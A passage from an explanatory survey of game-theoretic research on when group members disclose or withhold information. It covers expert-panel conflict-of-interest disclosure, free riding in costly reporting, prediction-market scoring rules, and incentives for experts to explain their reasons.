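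| Either member can report | Either member's | 0 | 3.4 |
| A decides 99% of the time, B 1% | A's | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| A decides 99% of the time, B 1% | B's | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Both must agree | Either member's | 3.8 | 3.8 |

As predicted, evaluators thought worse of members with more power. The differences between procedures were statistically significant, except that B's average evaluation was hardly higher when A decided than when B had a veto. Evaluators seem to have blamed B for belonging to the group.

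Evaluators also judged groups less harshly than individuals. When either member could report, silence meant that both had refused, and evaluators saw a message explaining this. Yet their average guess was 3.4 for each member, compared with 2.8 for a person deciding alone. Avoyan and Onuchic suggest that people get less blame for a decision they share. When both members had to agree to report, the average guess matched the prediction exactly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the average guesses fell between 2.8 and 4.0 and this was the only prediction in that range.

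In each treatment, 80 to 85 per cent of members reported cards above some cutoff and hid those below it. More than half of the members who nearly always decided the outcome used a cutoff of 4 or less, while close to half of those who needed their partner's agreement used 5. This fits the theory, which predicts that people hide less when they expect more blame for silence. The comparison between groups where both members had to agree and groups where either could report was inconclusive.

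### Conflicts of interest on expert panels

Ruth could hide behind Omar because the employer saw only that the pair had disclosed nothing. Expert panels often publish a signed report from each member, but outsiders may not know which members had a reason to slant theirs, such as having worked for the manufacturer of a drug the panel is assessing. In *Anonymous Accountability*, Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026) ask what a panel should publish about such conflicts of interest.

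In their model, a panel faces a yes-or-no question. Each expert has a private signal about the answer and a tie, such as a consulting contract, that favours one answer. More able experts' signals are more likely to be right, but the experts don't know how able they are. Each expert files a sealed report of yes or no, and reporting against a tie has a private cost that varies from expert to expert. After all the reports are in, an auditor publishes either nothing about the ties, each expert's tie, or only the number of ties on each side. Later the true answer becomes known, and the public revises its opinion of each expert's ability, an opinion the experts care about.

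These reports are opinions, not evidence, and nobody can decline to file one. An expert withholds information by reporting against their own signal.

### Why the count is enough

For an outsider who wants the right answer, the number of ties on each side is as informative as a full list of names, provided that the experts behave the same way under both policies. Suppose signals are right 75 per cent of the time, and experts whose signal conflicts with their tie follow the signal 80 per cent of the time. An expert tied to yes then reports yes 80 per cent of the time if yes is right and 40 per cent if it is wrong, so that report favours yes by 2 to 1. The other cases work out as follows:

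| Expert's tie | A report of yes favours | A report of no favours |
|---|---|---|
| To yes | Yes, by 2 to 1 | No, by 3 to 1 |
| To no | Yes, by 3 to 1 | No, by 2 to 1 |

Suppose two experts report yes and one reports no, and one of the three is tied to yes and the other two to no. If the expert tied to yes reported yes, the odds for yes are 2 × 3 × ½ = 3. If that expert reported no, the odds are 3 × 3 × ⅓ = 3. Moving an expert's tie from yes to no multiplies the odds for yes by 1.5 whichever way the expert reported, so for a given set of reports, the odds depend only on how many experts are tied to each side.

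The number of experts tied to yes is itself informative. With the same three reports, the odds for yes are 4.5 if no expert is tied to yes, 1.33 if all of them are, and 2.33 for an outsider who knows nothing about the ties. Lukyanov and Salakhov show that any coarser disclosure about the ties loses information if the experts' names stay on their reports and some, but not all, experts follow conflicting signals.

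The result doesn't require ties to be independent of each other or evenly split, but they must be unrelated to the true answer. It fails if a tie multiplies the odds implied by a yes and the odds implied by a no by different factors. In one of the paper's examples, two experts disagree, and the odds are either 15 to 28 or 10 to 3, depending on which expert has which tie.

### Where the 1:4:5 ratio comes from

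Experts behave differently under the three policies because each policy rewards them differently for following a signal that conflicts with a tie. Lukyanov and Salakhov find that when nearly everyone follows their tie, the reward is four times as large when nothing is published as when each expert's tie is named, and five times as large when the count is published in a very large panel. Their formulas also give the change in reputation that an expert with such a conflict can expect after each choice, measured here in units of the smallest reward.

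| What the auditor publishes | If the expert follows the tie | If the expert follows the signal | Reward for following the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert's tie | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | −2 | +2 | 4 |
| The count, in a very large panel | −2 | +3 | 5 |

Suppose Omar is on the panel and the public knows about his tie. If he reports against it, everyone knows that he followed his signal. His reputation will improve if the signal was right and suffer if it was wrong, and since he doesn't know his own ability, he expects the two effects to cancel out. If he reports in line with the tie, a mistake does his reputation little harm, because almost any expert with that tie would have said the same.

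If the auditor publishes nothing, Omar has no such excuse. The public sees only whether he was right, and he is more likely to be right if he follows his signal.

The count also makes Omar's credit and blame depend on the other experts. Suppose 20 experts had ties to the right answer but 21 gave it. At least one of the 21 must have gone against a tie and been right, but the public can't tell who, so they all share the credit. If two experts did this, there is twice as much credit to share. If one went against a tie and was right while another did so and was wrong, the two cancel out in the count and the public notices neither. Because experts who follow their signals are right more often than not, their reports tend to increase Omar's share of credit when he is right and reduce his share of blame when he is wrong.

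In a small panel, the count reveals more about who has which tie, so some of the excuse returns. The reward is 1 for a single expert, because the count then identifies the tie, and about 2.3 for a panel of three. It exceeds the reward for publishing nothing only with ten or more experts, and reaches 4.8 with fifty.

### When the count changes behaviour

Reputation gives experts a reason to follow their signals only if the public expects some of them to do so, because otherwise being right is not evidence of ability. Suppose the public expects 1 per cent of experts whose signals conflict with their ties to follow their signals. If the auditor publishes nothing, only 0.9 per cent find it worthwhile, and the expected share falls until everybody follows their tie. If the auditor names each expert's tie, only about 0.2 per cent find it worthwhile. If the auditor publishes only the count and the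 panel is very large, 1.1 per cent do, so the share can grow.

For this case, Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that with panels of 18 or more, the count policy has an equilibrium in which some experts follow conflicting signals. The other two policies have no such equilibrium, at least among those where all experts use the same cutoff for the cost they will accept. The proof assumes that costs are evenly spread and that signals are right less than about 66 per cent of the time on average. With better signals, the other policies can also support some honest reporting. Under the count policy, everybody following their tie is still an equilibrium too, but it doesn't survive if each expert has a small chance of following a conflicting signal regardless of cost.

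The 1:4:5 ratio assumes that experts don't know their own ability and don't care what the panel's client decides. It also assumes that ties are independent and equally likely to favour either answer, and that the true answer becomes known. If the true answer never becomes known, the count still gives a reward of 3 on the same scale in a very large panel, while the other policies give none when nearly everyone follows their tie.

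The auditor has to wait for every report before publishing the count, because experts who knew the count could adjust their reports to it. The public must also not already know the experts' ties, which rules out panels whose members' employers and funders are on record. Lukyanov and Salakhov don't claim that any institution uses the policy today.

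## Costly disclosure and free riding

The experts in the previous section followed their ties or protected their reputations. People without these motives, who all want the group to decide correctly, may still withhold evidence if disclosing it takes effort. Each can free ride, hoping that a colleague will speak up instead. In *Information aggregation with costly reporting*, Osborne, Rosenthal and Stewart (2018) work out how much a group loses through free riding.

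### When everybody knows the answer

Suppose a company will launch a new heater unless somebody reports a fault. Every engineer on the team has found the same fault, and the right decision is worth 1 to each of them. Writing the report reduces its author's payoff by c = 0.1.

A lone engineer would write the report, giving up 0.1 to gain 1. When there are several engineers, there is an equilibrium in which one always writes it and the others never do, but they all have to know whose job it is. If nothing distinguishes the engineers, it is more natural to look for an equilibrium in which each writes a report with the same probability.

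An engineer randomises only if writing the report and staying silent give her the same expected payoff. Writing gives her 1 − c, and staying silent gives her 1 if somebody else writes and 0 otherwise, so the two are equal when the chance that nobody else writes is c. If each of n engineers stays silent with probability s, then sⁿ⁻¹ = c, and the chance that nobody reports the fault is sⁿ = c^(n/(n − 1)).

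| Engineers | Chance that each one reports | Average number of reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 0.077 |
| 100 | 2.3% | 2.3 | 0.098 |

As the team grows, the chance that nobody reports rises towards 0.1, so adding engineers makes the decision worse. The engineers don't gain from a larger team either, since each one's expected payoff is 0.9 whether there are two of them or a hundred.

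Game theorists call this situation the volunteer's dilemma. The theory predicts that as a group grows, each person volunteers less often and the chance that nobody volunteers rises. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) confirmed the first prediction in the laboratory, but found that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer. They explain this by adding random variation to people's choices, which makes a large group likely to contain somebody who volunteers even when not volunteering has the higher expected payoff.

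### When each member knows a little

Engineers usually have different evidence, none of it conclusive. Suppose each runs a separate test. Half of all heaters are faulty, and the test result x is the probability of a fault given that test alone. Every x between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each engineer decides whether to report her result, at a cost of 0.1, without knowing what the others will do. The company then chooses whatever looks best given the reported results and the number of engineers who said nothing.

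There is an equilibrium in which engineers report only results above a cutoff, and the company launches the heater unless it receives a report. Solving for the cutoff gives these figures:

| Engineers | Lowest result they report | Chance of launching a faulty heater | Chance of withdrawing a sound one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 26% | 16% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 14% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 11% | 1% |
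| No limit | Approaches 1 | 10% | 0% |

Extra engineers help here because one or two tests don't reveal much, but adding engineers who stay silent never brings the chance of launching a faulty heater below 10 per cent. A company that saw all 20 results would be wrong less than 0.5 per cent of the time. Osborne and colleagues prove that, in a very large group, the probability of a right decision is at most 1 − c in at least one of the two cases (here, when the heater is faulty).

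Suppose the company caught 95 per cent of faulty heaters. In a very large team each engineer hardly ever reports, so the figure would barely change if one of them never did. For an engineer with near-certain proof of a fault, a report would then add at most 0.05 and cost 0.1, so she wouldn't write it. Nor would anyone else, so the company couldn't be catching 95 per cent. The figure can't settle below 90 per cent either. An engineer whose result is exactly at the cutoff is indifferent between reporting and staying silent, and in a large team that result makes her almost certain of the fault. The chance that the others miss it must therefore be almost exactly the cost of a report, 0.1.

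The same reasoning explains why moderate results stay hidden. If everyone with a result above 0.9 reported it, a team of 10,000 would produce so many reports that no single one would matter. The cutoff therefore rises as the team grows, and the average number of reports approaches −ln c, or about 2.3, when the heater is faulty and zero when it is sound.

Nobody in a large team reports reassuring results. If the heater is sound, very high results almost never occur, so the company would launch it anyway. In the reverse equilibrium, which also exists, silence leads the company to withdraw the heater, and engineers report only the most reassuring results. Osborne and colleagues find that the better equilibrium is the one in which silence leads to the option that was initially more likely to be right. If 80 per cent of heaters were sound, a very large team would decide correctly 98 per cent of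 the time when silence meant "launch" and 92 per cent when it meant "withdraw".

The model gives everyone the same stake in the decision. Osborne and colleagues conjecture that if stakes differed, the people who cared most would report, and the cost c would matter only relative to their stake. If the engineers who cared most valued the right decision at 2 instead of 1, the company would miss 5 per cent of faults. The results also rely on some tests being almost conclusive, though they still hold if there is a limit on how much one test can show, provided that limit is high enough.

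### Rules and payments that get people to speak

The company could commit in advance to a rule, such as withdrawing a heater only if three engineers report it, or scrapping any heater nobody writes about. Osborne and colleagues show that in a large group no such rule improves on choosing what looks best, as long as the rule treats all the engineers alike and they all behave alike.

Any engineer who sometimes reports gets at most 1 − c when she does. She chose to report, so staying silent can't have been worth more than 1 − c to her. If she stays silent, the rule must therefore lead to the wrong decision with probability at least c, either when the heater is faulty or when it is sound. With half of heaters faulty, her average payoff is at most 0.95, which is what a very large team gets with no rule.

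Rules that single people out avoid this limit. Suppose the company has 100 engineers, names 20 of them and ignores the rest. If all 20 report, it follows their results. If any of the 20 is silent, it does the opposite of what the other results suggest. One engineer's silence would make the wrong decision almost certain, so all 20 report, and the company decides wrongly less than 0.5 per cent of the time. The average payoff across the 100 engineers is above 0.97, compared with about 0.94 without the rule. The number of people to name doesn't depend on the size of the group, so in a very large group the average cost of reporting per person is negligible.

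The threat may not be credible. Suppose 19 reports show that the heater is dangerous, but the twentieth engineer has not bothered to write one. The rule requires the company to sell a heater it knows to be dangerous, which hurts the company and the other 19 engineers as much as the one being punished. If the engineers expect the company to relent, each can again leave the work to the others. A similar conflict arises when members must spend money or effort to find information. In *Information Acquisition in Committees*, Gerardi and Yariv show that the best rule to fix in advance may use the information badly once members have supplied it. If all the engineers know about the fault, however, the company needs no threat. It can name one engineer to write the report, and she will know that nobody else will do it.

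Payments between members solve the problem completely in this model. If k of the n engineers report, each of them receives (1 − k/n)c and each silent engineer pays kc/n. For example, if 3 out of 20 report, each of the 3 receives 0.085 and each of the other 17 pays 0.015. The amounts paid and received both total 0.255, so the company doesn't have to contribute anything. Everyone ends up 0.015 worse off, an equal share of the cost of three reports.

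When an engineer reports instead of staying silent, her own transfer changes by (n − 1)c/n in her favour, so the report costs her only c/n, or 0.005 here. Her report benefits all n engineers, and she gets 1/n of the total benefit. Because she now also bears 1/n of the cost, she reports exactly when the group as a whole gains. Osborne and colleagues prove that, with these transfers, the behaviour that is best for the group on average is an equilibrium. In the first example, with ten engineers who all know about the fault and behave alike, the transfers cut the chance that nobody reports from 0.077 to 0.006.

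Unlike a reward for an accurate forecast, the subsidy doesn't depend on what the report contains. It doesn't encourage useless reports, since each still costs its author c/n. But the company has to know what a report costs to write and be able to move money between people. Osborne and colleagues think an employer could do this through salaries, but that it would be harder to arrange among scientists advising a government or residents who might speak at a council meeting.

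### When the group also has to carry out the decision

Disclosure can have a downside even when it takes no effort, because bad news may discourage colleagues. *Decision Making and Implementation in Teams*, by Blanes i Vidal and Möller, studies teams whose members choose a project together, work on it and share the revenue, but cannot write contracts on how hard each will work.

Suppose Ines and Omar run a business and split its revenue equally. Project A earns 10 per unit of effort if the idea behind it works and 4 if it doesn't, and both are equally likely. An effort of e costs the person who makes it e²/2, so each chooses an effort equal to half the revenue they expect per unit. Omar then finds proof that the idea doesn't work, in which case project B would earn 4.5 per unit.

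If Omar shows Ines the proof, they switch to B, each puts in 2.25, and each gains 7.6. If he hides it, and Ines expects him to show whatever he finds, she still thinks A will earn 7 on average and puts in 3.5. Omar knows A will earn less, so he puts in 2 and gains 9, while Ines gains only 4.9. He therefore hides the proof, even though B is the better project. They would agree on the best project if both had the evidence, but Omar gains more from Ines's extra effort on A than from switching to B.

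A reward for disclosure solves the problem in this case. Omar gains about 1.4 by hiding the proof, and Ines could promise to pay him that much out of her 7.6. But suppose that A would earn only 1 per unit if the idea failed, and B would earn 1.2. Omar now gains 1.5 if he hides the proof and 0.54 if he shows it. Ines would also gain only 0.54 from B, so she would refuse to pay him the difference of 0.96, because she would lose money on the project. Omar would have another reason to speak if he had to reward Ines when she disclosed the same proof and he didn't, but if she has a one-in-four chance of finding it, that adds only 0.18. Blanes i Vidal and Möller conclude that rewards lead members to share everything in more cases, but not in all. Rewards sometimes fail because there is a limit on what members can be made to pay, since a large enough fine for hiding evidence would always work.

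The two could instead let a manager choose, with the rule that the manager picks B unless somebody proves that A's idea works. Omar then has no reason to hide his proof, since the manager picks B anyway if he stays silent. The drawback is that the manager also picks B when nobody has any evidence, although A looks better.

The effect of team size on disclosure depends on how members are rewarded. When members get fixed shares of the revenue, those in larger teams disclose less, because hiding bad news keeps more colleagues working hard. The published version, *Project selection and execution in teams* (2016), finds that members of larger teams may disclose more if rewards are well designed. Hiding a fact works only if no colleague has also found it, and that becomes less likely as the team grows.

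### An experiment with a price on talking

Puca, Saral and Sepe (2023), in *The Value of Consensus*, charged some laboratory groups for discussion. Each group of five had to guess whether a box held seven blue balls and three red ones or the reverse, and each member privately saw one ball drawn from it. A correct group decision earned every member 100 points, a wrong one earned nothing, and a failure to decide earned 1 point. Before voting, the group could open an online chat, which was free for some groups and cost every member 20 or 60 points per minute in others.

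Under majority rule, three members had to agree to open or close the chat. Under consensus, all five had to vote for the same box, any member could open the chat, and all five had to agree to close it. The table covers the rounds in which everyone saw one ball. A decision counts as best if it matched the combined evidence from all five balls.

| Price per minute | Voting rule | Groups that talked | Best decision | No decision |
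|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Majority | 100% | 95.6% | – |
| Free | Consensus | 100% | 94.4% | 1.1% |
| 20 points | Majority | 48.5% | 75.8% | – |
| 20 points | Consensus | 99.0% | 82.8% | 8.1% |
| 60 points | Majority | 52.8% | 87.0% | – |
| 60 points | Consensus | 100% | 81.5% | 15.7% |

When chat was free, groups did about equally well under the majority and consensus rules. When it had a price, about half of the majority groups didn't use it, while almost every consensus group still did. In theory, majority groups had no need to talk, since five people who each vote for the colour they saw always reach the best decision. In practice, they did much worse than that, particularly at the lower price.

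If a failure to decide counts as a mistake, the two rules do not differ statistically significantly in how often groups made the best decision at these prices. Among groups that decided, those under consensus did better, making the best decision 90.1 per cent of the time at the lower price and 96.7 per cent at the higher one. Higher prices led to shorter chats, and more consensus groups ran out of patience before they agreed.

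Consensus was more useful when one member was an expert who saw three balls, because a vote can't convey how strong the expert's evidence is. In groups with an expert, 9.9 per cent of consensus groups chose the wrong box at the lower price, compared with 19.0 per cent of majority groups. At the higher price, the figures were 15.2 and 15.9 per cent.

The members themselves paid for the extra talk under consensus. In groups without an expert, the average results and chat times imply that each person earned about 48 points a round under consensus and 65 under majority at the lower price of chat time, and about 44 and 70 at the higher price. Consensus looks better if wrong decisions mostly harm outsiders, as when a jury convicts an innocent person.

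In the experiment, unlike in the engineers' problem, everyone in the group paid once the chat opened, so nobody could save money by letting the others talk. The experiment therefore tests whether a group will pay for a discussion, but not whether members free ride within it. Puca and colleagues also changed the rule for opening the chat along with the voting rule, so consensus groups may have talked more because a single member could open the chat or because they needed to agree on a box.

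## Paying for forecasts and for the reasons behind them

The engineers and the members of the guessing groups gained when their group decided correctly. A decision maker can also consult outsiders who don't care what the group decides, and pay them for being right. These outsiders have no reason to slant a forecast, but how the decision maker pays them affects when they share it and whether they explain it.

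### Paying for accuracy

Suppose Ines, Omar and Ruth are now independent forecasters, and a company asks them how likely its new product is to succeed. The company can pay them using a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters earn the most on average by reporting their true beliefs. The logarithmic scoring rule, a common one, pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If Ines says 90 per cent, she scores ln 0.9, or −0.11, when the product succeeds and ln 0.1, or −2.30, when it fails. Scores are never above zero, so the company adds a fixed fee, which doesn't change what she should say.

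Suppose Ines believes that the chance is 90 per cent. If she reports r, her average score is 0.9 × ln r + 0.1 × ln(1 − r).

| What Ines reports | Her average score |
|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 |
| 80% | −0.36 |
| 90% | −0.33 |
| 99% | −0.47 |

A forecaster with belief p does best by reporting the r that satisfies p/r = (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is r = p. This holds if forecasters care about their average payment and not about risk.

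Paying each forecaster separately is wasteful because three people who have read the same market report would all be paid for it. Robin Hanson's market scoring rule uses a single public forecast that anyone can change. Whoever changes it receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the one it replaced. They can't affect the old score, so anyone who will report only once still does best by reporting truthfully. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, point out that this rule keeps the company from paying for the same information twice.

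In *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, Ghoneim and Williamson (2012) give the example of a software company that wants to know whether it will release a program in March or June. The public forecast opens at 50 per cent for March. One forecaster lowers it to 40, and another then raises it to 70.

| Change to the forecast | Payment if the release is in March | Payment if the release is in June |
|---|---|---|
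| From 50% to 40% | −0.22 | 0.18 |
| From 40% to 70% | 0.56 | −0.69 |
| Total that the company pays | 0.34 | −0.51 |

The total the company pays depends only on the opening forecast and the last one. If it opens at 50 per cent, it never pays more than ln 2, or about 0.69, however many people take part. The company can get the same result with a prediction market in which an automated market maker trades with everyone and sets the price. The price of a contract that pays $1 if the event happens serves as the forecast. Wang and Pfeiffer note that in most existing prediction markets, people trade directly with each other.

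Forecasters can gain a stake in the decision if the company acts on their forecasts. Suppose the company will launch whichever of two products has the higher forecast chance of success, and it can score only the forecast for the product it launches. The current forecasts are 60 per cent for product A and 50 per cent for B. Omar knows that A's true chance is 45 per cent and has no new information about B. If he says 45, the company launches B and he earns nothing. If he says 51, the company launches A, the worse product, and he gains about 0.04 on average. In a known remedy that Wang and Pfeiffer describe, the company gives every option some chance of being picked and divides each payment by that chance. Forecasters of an option with a one-in-ten chance are then paid ten times as much if the company picks it, which restores the incentive to be honest. But the company must then sometimes launch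 a product that it expects to do worse.

### When two people know the same thing

Suppose Ines and Omar have both seen a test result that raises the chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent. Whoever speaks first moves the forecast to 90 and expects to gain 0.37, the difference before rounding between −0.33 and −0.69 in the first table. The other finds the forecast already at 90 and earns nothing, so both rush to speak first.

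The company gets the information at once, as it wants, but the forecasters may waste money trying to be first. Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu (2021), in *Timely Information from Prediction Markets*, mention "courtsiders", people who attend tennis matches to send out the score a few seconds before the broadcast does. They also cite a $300 million cable between New York and Chicago that cut a signal's round-trip time from 14.5 to 13.1 milliseconds.

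In one of Schoenebeck and colleagues' models, an agent's chance of finding a fact is proportional to what the agent spends. Suppose ten agents may search, certainty costs a third of what the fact is worth, and the market pays the fact's full value to whoever reports it first, choosing at random if several find it. In the equilibrium where all agents behave alike, each finds the fact 29 per cent of the time. Together they spend 97 per cent of its value to find it 97 per cent of the time, so on average the search yields no net gain. One agent could have found it with certainty for a third of its value. The researchers propose a market that gives every truthful agent the same expected reward, so nobody gains from being early, and another that pays for each report's contribution to a value that declines over time.

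### When the facts only work together

Suppose that Ines and Omar have each tossed a fair coin in private, and the question is whether the coins match. Their two results together settle the question, but each of them knows only one result and so forecasts a 50 per cent chance. They can keep repeating these forecasts to each other without learning anything.

Showing the coins would settle the question, but neither Ines nor Omar wants to go first. If Ines shows her coin, the forecast stays at 50 and she earns nothing. Omar then knows the answer, so he moves the forecast to 0 or 100 and earns the whole gain of 0.69.

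Forecasts can reveal the information if the coins are slightly unfair. Suppose each lands heads 60 per cent of the time, so the chance of a match starts at 52 per cent. Ines puts that chance at 60 per cent if she has heads and 40 per cent if she has tails, so an honest forecast reveals her coin. Now suppose she forecasts once before Omar and again after him.

| What Ines does on her first turn | Her gain then | Omar's gain | Her gain on her last turn |
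|---|---|---|---|
| Gives her honest forecast | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Leaves the forecast at 52% | 0 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

She waits, and Omar, who has only one turn, gives her the answer. If he could wait too, he would.

### Who rushes and who waits

Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, asked when forecasters who think ahead will still be honest at once under Hanson's rule. The question reduces to the game in the table, where one person speaks both before and after another, because everyone who speaks between someone's two turns can be treated as a single rival. The answer then follows in three steps:

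1. On their last turn, people have no later profit to protect, so they report what they believe.
2. By the end, the forecast therefore reflects both people's facts, and the two of them together earn the same total whatever Ines does on her first turn.
3. Ines therefore wants to leave Omar as little as possible, and what he earns is whatever his fact adds to what she has already revealed.

*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) turns this into a general theory. Facts are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already knows the others, and complements if each is worth more. For a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a glance at the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain depends mostly on how close they are.

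Chen and Waggoner prove that everybody rushes in every equilibrium if the facts are strict substitutes, and that everybody waits as long as possible if they are strict complements. If the facts are not substitutes, there is some order of turns in which rushing is not an equilibrium. These results use demanding definitions that also cover partial and deliberately vague disclosures, since Ines could reveal only some of what she knows. Suppose that she and Omar both know a test result and each also holds one of the coins. By the reasoning above, she should disclose the test result immediately, before Omar does, and keep her coin to herself.

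The theorems also need people's forecasts to reveal the facts behind them. Earlier work needed similar conditions, including a 2012 paper by Michael Ostrovsky on when market prices eventually pool everything that traders know. The fair coins don't meet the theorems' condition because heads and tails lead to the same forecast of 50 per cent, so the forecasts reveal nothing even when traders are honest and prompt. This problem is separate from the one in which traders may delay a fact that their forecasts would reveal.

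Whether facts are substitutes also depends on how the company pays. Under the logarithmic rule, facts that are independent once the outcome is fixed are substitutes, so people disclose them immediately. Schoenebeck and colleagues give an example where such facts are not substitutes under the quadratic rule, another common proper scoring rule. The event has a 2 per cent chance, and each agent has an independent signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. The first agent to report expects to earn 0.0017, the second 0.0041, the third 0.0062 and the fourth 0.0051. A single positive signal raises the estimated chance only to 7.5 per cent, which hardly affects the score, so an agent who expects to be first does better to wait. Chen and Waggoner looked for a general way to choose a scoring rule that makes any set of facts substitutes, but their results are mostly negative.

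### Changing what the payment rewards

*Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) shows that delay is a common problem. In its main example, each reading is either above or below the true value by the same unknown amount, with equal chances, so two different readings reveal the truth, which lies halfway between them. An expert gets a reading on Sunday and another on Tuesday, and the public gets one on Monday. If the expert publishes on Sunday, there is a 50 per cent chance that the public works out the truth on Monday. An expert who keeps quiet until Tuesday has three readings and a 75 per cent chance of being the one to announce the truth, and under the logarithmic rule the expert chooses to wait.

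Ban also analyzes forecasters whose signals follow a normal distribution. With the logarithmic rule, they are honest and prompt if their signals are only weakly correlated, but not if the correlation is strongly positive or strongly negative. With the quadratic rule, someone who forecasts more than once is never honest at the first opportunity. He considers three remedies.

If all the forecasters receive the score of the final forecast, they all want it to be accurate. Suppose Ines and Omar can show their fair coins. Each scores 0 if both coins are shown and −0.69 otherwise, so both show their coins. But nobody has a reason to hurry, and people who know nothing receive the same payment as everyone else. If showing a coin takes effort, people free ride, as in the previous section.

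**Paying for one forecast only.** The company can score every change that a forecaster makes and pay only the lowest score. A second forecast can then lower the payment but not raise it, so people forecast once and honestly. They still choose when to forecast, and anyone who learns something new afterwards keeps it to themselves.

One remedy is to make forecasts lose value quickly enough over time that waiting isn't profitable. Ban favours this remedy because it makes people both honest and prompt, and shows that it works under mild conditions. The exception is when one person's signal determines the other's once the outcome is known. This is true of the coins, because if Ines knows they match, she can infer what Omar's shows from her own.

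Paying for a joint result can also correct the double counting in the hiring panel's pooled odds. *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem* (Peker, 2022) studies a group whose forecasts the decision maker averages. Everyone has seen some shared evidence, and experts have seen additional evidence. Averaging honest best guesses would again give the shared evidence too much weight, so Peker proposes paying everyone for the accuracy of the average. An expert who understands the problem then exaggerates their own forecast to offset that extra weight.

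Suppose five people are guessing how many heads a biased coin will give in 100 tosses. All five saw ten tosses with six heads, and one of them, an expert, saw ten more with seven heads. The expert's best guess is 65. If the other four guess 60 and the expert guesses 65, the average is 61. The expert would have to guess 85 to bring the average to 65.

Peker tested this online with 321 people, each playing the expert in a group whose other members were computer-generated and repeated the shared result. People paid for the accuracy of the group's average moved their forecasts further from the shared result than people paid for their own accuracy. The difference was 4.5 points in groups of five, 6.5 in groups of ten and 3.8 in groups of thirty. This shift was usually too small, and few people exaggerated consistently. In another experiment, with 295 people and human group members, the shift was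 3.4 points. A contest in which only the most accurate of ten experts won a prize produced no shift.

This method needs no extra questions and no record of past forecasts. But experts have to know how many of the others are relying on the shared evidence, which was easy in the experiment because the instructions told them. When there are several experts, each must also guess how much the others will exaggerate. The decision maker gets a number that is better on average, but still doesn't know what evidence each expert saw.

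### Reasons and overlapping evidence

Srinivasan and colleagues start from the same overlap but ask people to explain their opinions. In their model, evidence comes in small pieces, each known to a particular set of experts. One piece may be known only to Ines, another to Ines and Omar, and another to all three forecasters. An expert's opinion combines all the pieces they hold, and an explanation shows which pieces those are.

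Suppose Ines's evidence favours success by 8 to 1 and Omar's by 2 to 1. If the evidence they share favours success by 4 to 1, then Ines's own piece favours success by 2 to 1 and Omar's own piece favours failure by 2 to 1. All the evidence together then favours success by 4 × 2 × ½, or 4 to 1. But if the shared evidence favours success by only 2 to 1, then Ines's own piece favours it by 4 to 1, Omar's adds nothing, and the total is 8 to 1. Ruth can't tell from the two opinions alone which case she is in. If Ines and Omar explain their reasons, she can start with Ines's 8 to 1 and adjust only for the part of Omar's evidence that Ines lacks, multiplying by ½ in the first case and by 1 in the second.

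Srinivasan and colleagues call the new part of each report the expert's residual signal. To calculate its value, they assume that signals follow a normal distribution and that any two experts share a fixed fraction of their evidence. The table sets this fraction to one half and expresses what a listener learns as the number of experts with entirely separate evidence who would be equally informative.

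| Experts who have spoken | Forecasts only | With reasons, if new evidence soon runs out | With reasons, if experts keep bringing new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 2.64 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 3.75 |
| No limit | 2 | 2 | 4.86 |

In the third column, each expert adds half as much new evidence as the one before. In the last column, the second expert also adds half as much as the first, but each later expert adds 87 per cent as much as the one before. With forecasts alone, any number of experts is worth no more than two independent ones, because listeners can't separate new evidence from repetition. In this model, reasons speed up learning unless the experts share no evidence or share all of it, in which case reasons add nothing. Reasons also raise the limit if later experts still have something new to say.

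### Paying for the reasons

To make it worth an expert's effort to write reasons, Srinivasan and colleagues add a supervisor between the experts and the decision maker. Their scheme works as follows:

1. Experts arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports and the supervisor's forecasts so far.
2. The expert gives the supervisor a forecast and may add reasons, at a cost of c.
3. The supervisor reads the report and gives the decision maker an updated forecast.
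4. Once the outcome is known, the supervisor earns a logarithmic score for every forecast along the way. Each expert earns an amount proportional to how much the supervisor's forecast improved after that expert's report.

The supervisor's best policy is to forecast honestly. The supervisor has no private evidence, and each expert has already taken account of the earlier reports, so the supervisor adopts the expert's forecast. The expert therefore earns the same with or without giving reasons, and leaves them out. Later experts then can't tell what is new, so their forecasts are less accurate and the supervisor is worse off.

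The supervisor commits in advance to ignore any report that comes without reasons, so an expert who gives only a forecast doesn't change the supervisor's forecast and earns nothing. The decision maker must also pay enough to cover the cost of writing the reasons. If an expert's evidence is expected to improve the score by 0.37 and writing costs 0.5, the decision maker has to multiply the score by at least 1.36. For a later expert who is expected to add only 0.02, the multiplier must be at least 25, so reasons become more expensive as new evidence runs out. With large enough payments, there is an equilibrium in which every expert reports honestly and gives reasons.

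The commitment matters because a supervisor who receives an accurate forecast without reasons would score better by breaking the commitment and using the forecast. If experts expect that, they stop explaining, just as the engineers stopped reporting when they expected the company to relent. Srinivasan and colleagues note that the decision maker could do the supervisor's job, but would have to make the same commitment and report their own beliefs honestly.

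The equilibrium is also weaker for reasons than for forecasts. Experts lose money by misstating their forecast, but they earn the same from any set of reasons that would justify it. For instance, Omar could credit his opinion to a report he never read, and the supervisor's forecast would move just as far. Reasons in this model are therefore not quite evidence, because experts can make them up. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying each expert a share of the supervisor's later scores. False reasons would mislead later experts and lower those scores, so experts would earn the most by giving their true reasons.

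### A reason that moves nothing

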